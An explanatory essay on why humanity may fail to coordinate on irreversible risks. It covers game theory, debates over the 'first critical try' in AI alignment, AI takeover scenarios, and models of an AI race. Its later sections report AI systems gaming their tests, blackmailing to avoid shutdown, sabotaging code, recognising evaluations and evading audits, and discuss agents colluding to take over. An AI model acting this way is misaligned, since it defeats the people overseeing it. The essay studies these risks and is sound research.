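# Why humanity may be poor at coordinating on problems that allow no second chance

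## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A one-shot problem is one where people can't recover from a bad enough failure and try again. Writers on existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, often claim that humanity is especially bad at acting together on such problems. Societies solve many shared problems, but they tend to fail a few times first, and failing at a one-shot problem may leave nobody able to use the lesson. The most discussed example is AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, even when the systems could do otherwise. If a very capable system pursued something else and took control, people might be unable to regain it.

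People who make this claim expect failure for three reasons. The parties disagree about values and facts, so they may not even agree that they have a problem. They feel no shared urgency about a disaster that has never happened. They also get no corrective feedback, which is information from survivable errors that lets people improve the next attempt. Fuller, writing in 2016 for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank, denies that people could make a technological error too large to recover from. Other doubters answer that smaller failures do give warning, or that a catastrophe threatening everybody makes restraint easier. The AI safety researchers Buck Shlegeris and Rohin Shah have disagreed about what to conclude from how humanity handled earlier global dangers.

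### Free riding

Acting together is hard even when everyone would survive a failure. David Hume described the difficulty in his *Treatise* of 1739–40, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes. He argued that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share because each sees that the project will collapse if he drops out, but a thousand cannot because each "seeks a pretext to free himself of the trouble and expense". Social scientists now call this a collective action problem, in which each party gains by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed. Free riding means benefiting from others' contributions without contributing.

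Suppose ten countries could each pay 20 toward a safeguard, and each payment produces 100 of benefit, spread evenly over all ten. A country gets only 10 back from its own payment, so it does better not to pay, whatever the other nine do. Yet if all ten pay, each ends up 80 better off than if none does. Protection against a global disaster has this structure because it also covers countries that paid nothing toward it. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), a research centre at Oxford, therefore expected individual nations to underinvest in it.

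Hume's contrast between two neighbours and a thousand matters for AI because the most important parties are a few companies and governments. Each member of a small group can see that its own withdrawal would make a difference, so it is less tempted to free ride.

### Two games

Game theorists usually study the problem in miniature. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play a game a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later supplied the story that made it famous, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) recounts. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each of them freedom in return for a confession that convicts the other. If both confess, both serve time. If both stay silent, both get token sentences. Staying silent counts as cooperating and confessing as defecting. With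 the payoffs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod made standard, the game looks like this, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects scores 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defecting is therefore each player's best move whatever the other does, and two players who see this score 1 each when they could have scored 3. A prisoner's dilemma is any game in which each player always does better by defecting, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect. Players can reach the worse outcome without being malicious or misinformed.

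In a coordination game, by contrast, each player wants to cooperate as long as the others do. The usual example is the stag hunt, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose the stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare 3, and a failed stag hunt 0. Neither hunter gains by deserting a partner who stays, so the only obstacle is doubt about the partner. A hunter who thinks the partner will stay with probability *p* expects 4*p* from the stag and 3 from the hare, and so should stay only if *p* is at least three quarters. Cooperation is harder in larger groups. If the hunt needs ten other people and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of turning up, all ten turn up only about 35 per cent of the time.

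Reassurance is enough for cooperation in the stag hunt, because hunters who believe each other's promises have no reason to break their own. It fails in the prisoner's dilemma. A prisoner who believes the other's promise of silence has more reason to confess, since confessing gains him 2, compared with 1 if he expects the other to confess.

People may not know which game they are in. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) considers two players who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1 but imposes an expected loss of *r* on both. If two such processes are twice as dangerous as one and *r* is 3/4, the players face a prisoner's dilemma. A player who starts alone gains 1/4 while the other loses 3/4, each loses 1/2 if both start, and each gets 0 if neither does. The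 game becomes a stag hunt if *r* is 3/2 and we make the extreme assumption that a second process adds no danger because the first already brings all there is. A player who starts alone then loses 1/2, so neither gains by abandoning mutual restraint, but a player who expects the other to start loses 3/2 by holding back and only 1/2 by joining in. Two developers who disagree about how large the risk is, or about whether risks add up, may think they are in different games, which is one way disagreement about facts hinders cooperation.

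### Why repetition helps

Most rivals meet more than once. In a repeated game, players can punish defection in later rounds, which can make cooperation worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. The harshest such policy is grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. The weight a player puts on the next round relative to the present one is written δ and lies between 0 and 1. It can represent patience or, as in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), the probability that the interaction continues.

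Against a grim-trigger opponent, a player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, which is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every round after that:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ turns the condition into 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

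At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. At δ = 0.2, the figures are 3.75 and 5.25, so the threat no longer deters defection. The threat is believable because once both players are defecting, neither can do better by cooperating alone. The condition is fairly mild. If δ is the chance of another round, a game at the threshold lasts only two rounds on average. A bigger temptation makes the condition stricter. If a single defection brought 20 instead of 5, δ would have to be at least 17/19, or about 0.89.

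Repetition makes cooperation possible, but not necessarily likely. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing course alone. Mistakes can also disrupt cooperation. If both players use tit for tat, a milder policy of copying the other player's last move, one accidental defection sets off a long chain of alternating retaliation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the average payoff in a long game with occasional errors approaches the mean of the four payoffs, which here is 2.25 instead of 3. More forgiving policies can restore cooperation, but only if there are later rounds.

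### When there may be no next round

Suppose both players know that round ten is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so both defect. Since both will defect in round ten whatever happens in round nine, they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to each earlier round, so both defect from the first round on.

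Real people do not follow this reasoning that far. In experiments that *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022) summarises, players cooperated more at the start when the game had more rounds, and less as it went on. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that people's cooperation in the final round is typically 10 to 20 per cent. So a minority cooperate even when no later rounds remain, which is somewhat reassuring in a two-player game but much less so when a single defector can ruin everyone.

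The risk of a catastrophe between rounds lowers δ, the weight a player gives the next round. If δ would be 0.95 in a safe world, and *h* is the chance that a catastrophe strikes before the next round and makes every later round worth 0, then δ falls to 0.95 × (1 − *h*). With the payoffs in the table, cooperation remains worthwhile until *h* passes about 47 per cent per round, so a modest background risk does little to weaken the case for cooperating.

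The greater difficulty is a defection that leaves no chance to punish it afterward. A state or company that expects one decisive move to leave its rivals unable to respond has no reason to fear punishment. If the move destroys everybody, nobody is left to punish it. The prospect of being destroyed too can be enough to deter a party, but only if it believes that destruction is likely.

### Two meanings of "one-shot"

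Game theorists call a game one-shot when the players play it only once. In writing on existential risk, the word describes a failure that nobody can reverse. A situation can fit one meaning without the other. A tourist haggling in a market he will never visit again plays a single game, and the worst that can happen is that he overpays for a rug. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with each other for decades and had many chances to reward and punish each other, but throughout that time they might not have been able to recover from an all-out nuclear war.

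*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studies a game that combines many rounds with one irreversible loss. Players in an imagined AI race choose between safe and unsafe development in each round, and unsafe choices build up a risk of losing everything. In any single round, the unsafe choice earns more whatever the other player does, and two unsafe players earn 2 each while two safe players earn 1 each. Only the accumulated risk creates a dilemma. Over the whole race, two players who always choose safety can expect 59 each, while two who never do can expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of avoiding ruin. Both therefore do worse by always choosing unsafe development once the risk of ruin passes about 13 per cent. Ruin affects only the player who took the risk, so the game is a milder case than a shared catastrophe.

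A danger can therefore be one-shot, in the sense of irreversible, even when the parties deal with each other for years. AI companies watch and respond to one another month by month, and they could continue to do so even if alignment allows no retry after the first critical try, the first time that AI systems could take over if they tried. The condition δ ≥ 0.5 may well hold between the companies, but they would have no chance to learn from the failure itself.

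### Trial and error, and the "uncommons"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for treating existential risks as a separate category largely because they allow no second chance. "There is no opportunity to learn from errors," he wrote in *Existential Risks* (2002). People's instincts and institutions for handling danger developed in response to wild animals, car accidents, epidemics and wars, which happened many times without destroying humanity. Waiting to see what happens and then limiting the damage cannot work for a disaster with no aftermath. Bostrom concluded that people must foresee new kinds of threat and pay for prevention before any of them has occurred. He also called reductions in existential risk a global public good, which adds a free-rider problem to the inability to learn from errors. One of his examples is an early description of misalignment, in which a superintelligent machine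 told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked.

The premise is nearly true by definition, since nobody learns from their own extinction. But people may still be able to learn something about an existential risk beforehand. Bostrom himself pointed out that small meteor impacts help people estimate the odds of large ones, though he thought that most of the serious risks have no such precedent. Fuller goes further and denies that humans can annihilate themselves. His objection would remove the worry only if it held for every technology, including those nobody has built yet.

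The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener contrasted this problem with the most familiar collective action problem, the tragedy of the commons, in which people with free access to a shared resource use it up. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) argued that societies can overcome tragedies of the commons if they learn through experience to act collectively, but that they cannot learn this way from rare catastrophic risks, the "uncommons". Wiener's 2005 review of books by Jared Diamond and Richard Posner had already described the mechanism. As a resource runs short, prices rise or other signs of scarcity appear, and markets, monitoring and sanctions can limit overuse. Wiener also counted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs, as a success of collective action on a global scale. A rare catastrophe, however, may not worsen gradually enough to give warning, and may leave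 no time to respond.

Wiener named three sources of neglect: the "unavailability heuristic", "mass numbing" and "underdeterrence". The first builds on the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind (Yudkowsky, 2008). Most people, for example, wrongly guess that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter, because words beginning with R are easier to recall. A disaster that has never happened supplies no examples. Mass numbing is a failure to respond emotionally to harm on a large scale. *Feeling It*, an article in the University of Oregon's *Cascade*, describes how a photograph of one drowned three-year-old set off a surge of donations for Syria, while a war that killed more than 400,000 people drew a comparatively muted response. Underdeterrence is too little pressure on those who create the risk. In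 the extreme case, it arises because the harm would destroy the courts and regulators that might have penalised it.

The expected losses are too large to explain the neglect. Posner valued a life at $50,000, far below the roughly $7 million the US government used, and still put the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion. By that estimate, removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is worth $600 million.

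Some psychological evidence suggests that people exaggerate rare risks instead of neglecting them. Yudkowsky also cites a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues in which people severely overestimated how often rare causes of death occur. Wiener's review mentions research by Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and others showing that people sometimes overstate rare and dreaded risks and neglect routine ones. The findings can plausibly be reconciled if rarity matters less than whether vivid examples exist. A catastrophe without precedent would then still get too little attention. Wiener expected experts to worry more than the public about such risks, whereas the public often worries more about dangers that people have experienced. He thought that the inability to learn from experience justifies precaution more than uncertainty does. But he noted that precaution can also backfire, for example if an attempt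 to deflect an asteroid makes the collision worse.

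## Whether AI alignment really allows only one try

The argument that alignment is a one-shot problem has several steps, and critics dispute different ones. If AI systems become able to take over permanently, whatever keeps them from trying must work the first time it matters, and until then people can test it only on systems too weak to succeed. The conclusion that failure is likely also depends on the claim that people learn too little about stronger systems from such tests.

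### Yudkowsky's case

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the argument in 2022 in a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the funder Open Philanthropy, quotes the central passage in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). In it, Yudkowsky grants that developers can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems, but argues that they cannot learn from a catastrophic error in a system strong enough to commit one. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work.

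Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. One of the three failures he draws on is the loss of the Viking 1 lander, which had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Nobody could go and fix it, but its engineers had designed it to accept new software by radio. On 11 November 1982 they sent an update to manage the battery better, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then receive no further updates, including one to undo the mistake. AI developers who plan to retrain or shut down a misbehaving system also rely on a repair channel, which a capable system might disable on purpose.

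Yudkowsky's second example is the Mars Observer, which cost $813 million. NASA lost contact with it after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess afterwards was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines over eleven months in zero gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics, had flown earlier probes and could test equipment in a vacuum chamber, but no test on Earth reproduced eleven months in zero gravity. Yudkowsky argues that AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood its probe. He also thinks they face a bigger jump, from AI that could not kill everyone to AI that could.

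The third is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes because they calculated that a German army would need at least three days to cross the forest, long enough for French troops to arrive. In May 1940 the Germans crossed fast enough to win. Some of the lessons France had drawn from the previous war were wrong, and it did not get to extend the line and try again.

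Critics often point out that many errors along the way will be small and recoverable. Yudkowsky calls this a fallacy of composition, which means assuming that a whole shares the properties of its parts. A shoe company can redesign a bad shoe many times, but its founders usually get one attempt at the company. He similarly answers people who expect AI to improve gradually by noting that German battalions crossed the border one after another, but France had no time to rebuild its defences between the first and the second.

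Yudkowsky also argues that low-stakes tests cannot show whether an agent that can reason about its situation is safe when the stakes are high. Lending a trustee ten dollars does not show whether he is safe with a billion, because a thief can see that ten dollars is not worth stealing. Likewise, a misaligned AI system that knows it is too weak to take over has reason to behave well for now. Space probes and forests do not adjust their behaviour in this way, so this argument supports his conclusion more strongly than his historical examples do.

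Yudkowsky's examples show that careful people with relevant experience can fail at something they get to do only once, but he chose them because they failed, so they are not evidence of how often this happens. He says that aerospace engineers' methods produce probes that succeed more often than not. He attributes this to the engineers attempting only what should work according to established science, and he thinks no comparable science exists for superintelligence. The Maginot Line is also an imperfect example of an irreversible loss, because France regained its independence with the help of undefeated allies abroad, whereas a takeover that reached everybody would leave no one to help.

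### What people can learn beforehand

According to commenters on *Irretrievability*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano responded to the 2022 list by saying that Yudkowsky had conflated two claims. Christiano agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he rejected the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. The second claim does not follow from the first.

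Carlsmith also distinguishes having only one try from being likely to fail it. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water would get no second chance if it contained a deadly poison, but it almost certainly doesn't. A critical try is frightening only if there is some reason to expect failure. Developers could even pass one without having solved anything. If they were unsure whether a system was only pretending to be aligned, they might deploy it and survive because their training methods happened not to produce that kind of deception. Carlsmith does not recommend this, since the gamble would be unacceptable even if it succeeded.

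He also points out that developers can learn from failures that are not existential, for instance by catching an AI system trying to take over. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time, and he gives the moon landing as an example. Engineers can do this by working first in safer settings that are similar enough to the real one to justify confidence. Carlsmith thinks the core worry about AI is that no such settings exist, and he insists that this is a separate claim that needs its own defence.

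NASA rehearsed for both the moon landing, which succeeded, and the Mars Observer mission, which failed, so the history of spaceflight supports both sides. Rehearsal works when it happens to include the problem that would otherwise have caused the failure.

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never denied people could learn something, and that his critics kept proving this when the question was always whether people could learn enough. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, answered that the dispute is then about how much transfers from weaker systems, and that *Irretrievability* contains no argument that would settle the amount. In his summary of the hopeful view, if a form of misalignment appears early, researchers can study it while it is still survivable, and if it appears late, the earlier systems will be trustworthy enough to do a great deal of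 useful work first.

Sam Marks, who works on alignment at Anthropic, said in the same discussion that each new level of AI capability brings some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker systems can lower that probability substantially. In his view, this process continues until a catastrophe happens or people hand over to AI systems that can deal with whatever comes next.

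An invented example illustrates where he and Yudkowsky differ. Suppose there are five levels and each carries a 10 per cent risk. Humanity's chance of surviving all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. If preparation halves every risk, the chance rises to 77 per cent. Now suppose that the first four levels carry a risk of only 2 per cent each, and the fifth, where AI systems first become able to take over, carries 50 per cent. If lessons from weaker systems halve the four small risks but have no effect on the large one, the chance of survival rises only from 46 to 48 per cent. Both cases allow plenty of learning before the critical try, but the learning makes that try safer only in the first case.

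### Keeping AI systems from being able to take over

People would face no critical try if AI systems never gained the ability to take over. Carlsmith calls that ability a decisive strategic advantage and describes four forms of it. He asks which of these people could prevent while still building superhuman AI agents and using them throughout the economy.

| Kind of advantage | What would be enough for a takeover | Could people prevent the advantage from arising? |
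|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries | Plausibly, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to every single agent |
| Coordinated | A group of agents choose to act together, and are able to | Harder, because people may need some of those agents to restrain the others |
| Short-term correlated | Many agents seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Hardest, because blocking communication between agents does not prevent it |
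| Long-term correlated | Many agents seek power over a long period, without coordinating | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to notice and respond |

Carlsmith thinks preventing a unilateral advantage is possible and worth a good deal of effort. It would be difficult if one agent could gain power very quickly, for instance by copying or improving itself. The larger problem is that the obvious way to restrain a powerful AI agent is with other powerful AI agents. For example, stopping a superintelligent hacker may require a superintelligent defender. If every system strong enough to stop the hacker is also an AI agent, they could all join forces with the hacker and take over.

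People might prevent this by stopping the agents from communicating privately, or by relying more on tools that are not agents. Carlsmith considers such measures an important defence against systems that are only somewhat superhuman. He is less hopeful about highly superintelligent ones, and thinks some group of agents will probably gain a coordinated advantage eventually if development continues unabated.

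Agents can also act at the same time without agreeing to. A war or a natural disaster might make a grab for power more attractive to many of them at once, and one agent's visible attempt might persuade others to join in. People have a better chance if the attempts are spread out. If two agents escape six months apart, people may have time to deal with the first before the second becomes a problem, but they would not if the escapes were only days apart. If people were too weak to recover even from attempts spread over a long period, however, the attempts would not have to come so close together to ruin them.

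In Carlsmith's analysis, people can plausibly avoid depending on the good intentions of any single AI system, but will find it much harder to avoid depending on those of AI systems as a group. One commenter on his essay adds that people might lose meaningful control without any AI system gaining a decisive advantage, if competition keeps rewarding those who leave more decisions to AI.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more optimistic argument for limiting AI's power in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but argue that humans would lose control only if capable systems also acquired great power and then used it against people. Writers who worry about superintelligence mostly despair of keeping AI from acquiring such power and put their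 hopes in alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think limiting AI's power is more promising than relying on alignment.

They propose methods that engineers already use for other dangerous systems. Operators can give an AI system only the access a task requires, make its actions reversible, and install automatic cut-outs that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can supervise stronger ones. Regular audits and live monitoring would let people step in without approving every decision.

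Narayanan and Kapoor also think that society knows how to correct companies that neglect safety. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed at the expense of safety because the harm fell on other people, and regulation ended those races by making the companies pay for it. In self-driving cars, the cautious company Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They expect something similar for most uses of AI. They count social media as a warning, since regulators have been slow and researchers still dispute how much harm the companies cause. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

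All of these corrections came after accidents that left regulators, competitors and most customers unharmed. The record is good evidence that societies learn from survivable failures, which Yudkowsky does not deny. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a company could be so large that an accident "might take down civilization with it", and in response they recommend decentralisation and resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and recover. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sums up preparation for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." In May 2026, however, he and Kapoor asked why governments had been reluctant to invest in resilience, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

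Their position depends heavily on the prediction that AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people using AI. They predict, for example, that it will not do much better than trained teams at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, and also rejects the idea that control is enough without alignment. Even if the prediction is right, Carlsmith's point about coordination still applies. If people can keep up with powerful AI only by using powerful AI themselves, their defence depends on how their own AI systems behave.

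### Making early mistakes correctable

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) starts from the opposite assumption, that developers will soon build systems whose alignment matters a great deal and will not have time to understand them properly. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers would train a model and audit it at several stages, for example by trying to provoke bad behaviour and by inspecting its internal workings. If they found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, rewind the training and try again. They would release the model only once it passed, and keep monitoring it afterwards.

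The company had already done this on a small scale. Partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 exploited flaws in the tests for their programming tasks instead of solving the problems, and the company partly fixed this by changing the training.

The plan rests on the hypotheses that a reasonably small number of rounds will produce a model with no remaining warning signs, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned. Anthropic does not claim to be certain of either, and it describes one way the process could undermine itself. Every round of retraining selects slightly for models that pass the audits, and a model can pass either because it is aligned or because it is misaligned in a way the audits miss.

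Suppose that each training attempt has a probability *a* of producing an aligned model, that aligned models always pass, and that a misaligned model slips through with probability *m*. The chance that the first model to pass is misaligned is then

(1 − *a*)*m* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*m*).

If the audits miss 1 per cent of misaligned models and half of all attempts produce an aligned model, the developer needs about two attempts, and the model that passes is misaligned about 1 per cent of the time. If only one attempt in a hundred produces an aligned model, the developer needs about fifty attempts, and the model that passes is misaligned about half the time. A long run of failures is therefore a reason to distrust the model that eventually passes. Anthropic thinks that excellent versions of all the proposed checks might survive thousands of rounds, but that with only two or three checks and some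 bad luck, a handful of rounds could lead to failure.

The checks also need to fail independently. Six checks that each miss 40 per cent of misaligned models would together miss only 0.4 per cent if their failures were unrelated, but still 40 per cent if they all missed the same models. Anthropic argues that a model at roughly the level of a human expert would struggle to evade half a dozen good checks at once. One of its reasons is that such a model could probably not do much more reasoning than current models without writing it down.

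That reason has since become weaker. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In response, Lindsey's team at Anthropic is working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

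*Putting up Bumpers* does not claim that its approach would work for systems that reason far better than people. Audits of such systems might never stop finding problems, or might stop because the systems had found ways around the audits that no human tester had imagined. Like Yudkowsky, the essay compares the likely state of alignment knowledge unfavourably with aerospace engineering. Its plan is to get many tries at aligning human-level systems and then use those systems for research on how to align stronger ones. The plan still ends in a critical try, but people would have the human-level systems' help in preparing for it.

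### Whether the lessons carry over

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seemed to him "pretty well aligned", but that he remained very worried about alignment in the future. Whether that worry is justified depends largely on how far the effects of alignment training extend beyond the cases that developers trained on.

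*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated a failure of this kind. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. The researchers attributed this mainly to a gap in the models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations. That had been adequate for models that people mostly used for chat, but not for models acting on their own with software tools. An alignment method had stopped working because people began using the models differently, well before superintelligence.

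The researchers tried to correct the misbehaviour by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down temptations similar to those in the tests. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22 per cent to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

Examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked Claude for advice worked better, though Claude itself had no temptation to resist in them. Three million tokens of these very different examples (a token is a word or part of a word) matched the effect of 85 million tokens of imitation test scenarios, and the resulting model also did best on a broader audit. The imitation scenarios had no such wider benefit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on them, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved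 in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

In another experiment the team trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave, together with stories about AI systems that behaved well. The blackmail rate dropped from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not written to address blackmail. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

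So alignment training can carry over to situations quite unlike the training material, and researchers learned how to make it do so by experimenting on models that could not kill anyone, as Christiano and Marks would expect. But the experiments mostly tested whether lessons carry over between situations at about the same level of capability. On the critical try, the lessons must carry over to a system that, unlike any model in the study, could succeed if it tried to take over. Kutasov and colleagues saw improvements in every Claude model released from Opus 4.5 onward, but say they have no systematic evidence about how their methods fare as models become more capable.

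Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on what their earlier training data included about how they should behave. Developers can use this earlier training to improve behaviour, and the researchers substantially reduced misbehaviour this way. The result also means that fine-tuning examples alone do not determine how a model will act in other situations.

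Newer models have continued to produce new problems. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, applied false labels and coached whistleblowers while acting as autonomous agents. Developers do not always fix the problems they recognise. Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests in 2026, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this partly to two alignment flaws that the company had described in earlier reports. In December, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

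Lindsey's assessment is compatible with the results from May. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most straightforward training generalised badly, and they needed many attempts to find material that did better. They could tell which material worked better because they had a separate test. Such tests are becoming harder to trust because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* gives this as the reason Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to show no misalignment in Anthropic's evaluations.

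The main hope for closing the gap is that AI systems will do the research. *Alignment is not solved* argues that if humans could work out how to align superintelligence, so could an automated researcher of human ability, and that Claude is now close to being one. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten categories of failure, such as deception and privacy violations, and found training methods that improved scores on all ten without making the models less capable.

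In *Teaching Claude Why*, the imitation scenarios also improved scores on the targeted tests but did little for behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges that measuring the success of alignment research, as opposed to counting common failures, is "enormously challenging". If people cannot check an automated researcher's work, they have to trust the researcher, and the decision to rely on it becomes a critical try of its own. Greenblatt thinks that most of the problem lies in handing safety work over to AI systems that will do it well. He also thinks that "first critical try" could reasonably refer to the handover, to the first moment when AI systems could take over by conspiring, or to the superintelligence that those systems eventually build.

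How much people learn before any of these moments depends partly on how long they have. Marks lists the time available with weaker systems, and how similar those systems are to their successors, among the factors that determine how much preparation helps. *Putting up Bumpers* acknowledges that aligning even a human-level model could be enormously slow and expensive, in which case its plan works only if competitors and regulators let developers take as long as they need.

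## Formal models of rivals who face the same catastrophe

Developers can take as long as they need only if their rivals don't hurry. Economists and political scientists have built formal models in which rivals race for a valuable technology and one party's failure ruins everyone. Each party has a reason to be careful, because it would lose everything too. But its own care doesn't protect it from a careless rival, so it may see little point in holding back. The models' conclusions conflict, mostly because their assumptions differ about what happens to a party that holds back alone.

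### Cutting corners to finish first

Much of the later work builds on a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever safety levels the other teams chose.

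A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The enmity between the teams, *e*, runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

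*s* = µ / (*en*),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Teams are less careful when they have more rivals or dislike them more. They are also less careful when µ is small, because cutting corners then does more to decide the race.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

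| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ = 5 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

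More surprisingly, it is dangerous for rivals to know each other's capabilities. The leader then chooses the highest safety level that won't tempt the runner-up to undercut it. If the leader is ahead by Δ, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level lower than the leader's by Δ, which is no longer worthwhile once the leader's level has fallen to Δ/*e*. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.3 therefore supports a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

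This finding depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck, so that a lead improves a state's chances without guaranteeing victory. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. The first effect is stronger unless small leads nearly decide the race, so in most of the races they model, it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

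The finding about the number of competitors has held up better. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all important tasks.) In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of the total into speed, which raises the risk of doom. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

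Every team in the Armstrong model has to race, and a disaster is never worse for a team than a win by its bitterest enemy. So the model can't show whether a bad enough catastrophe would make all the teams stop.

### Why a worse catastrophe might deter nobody

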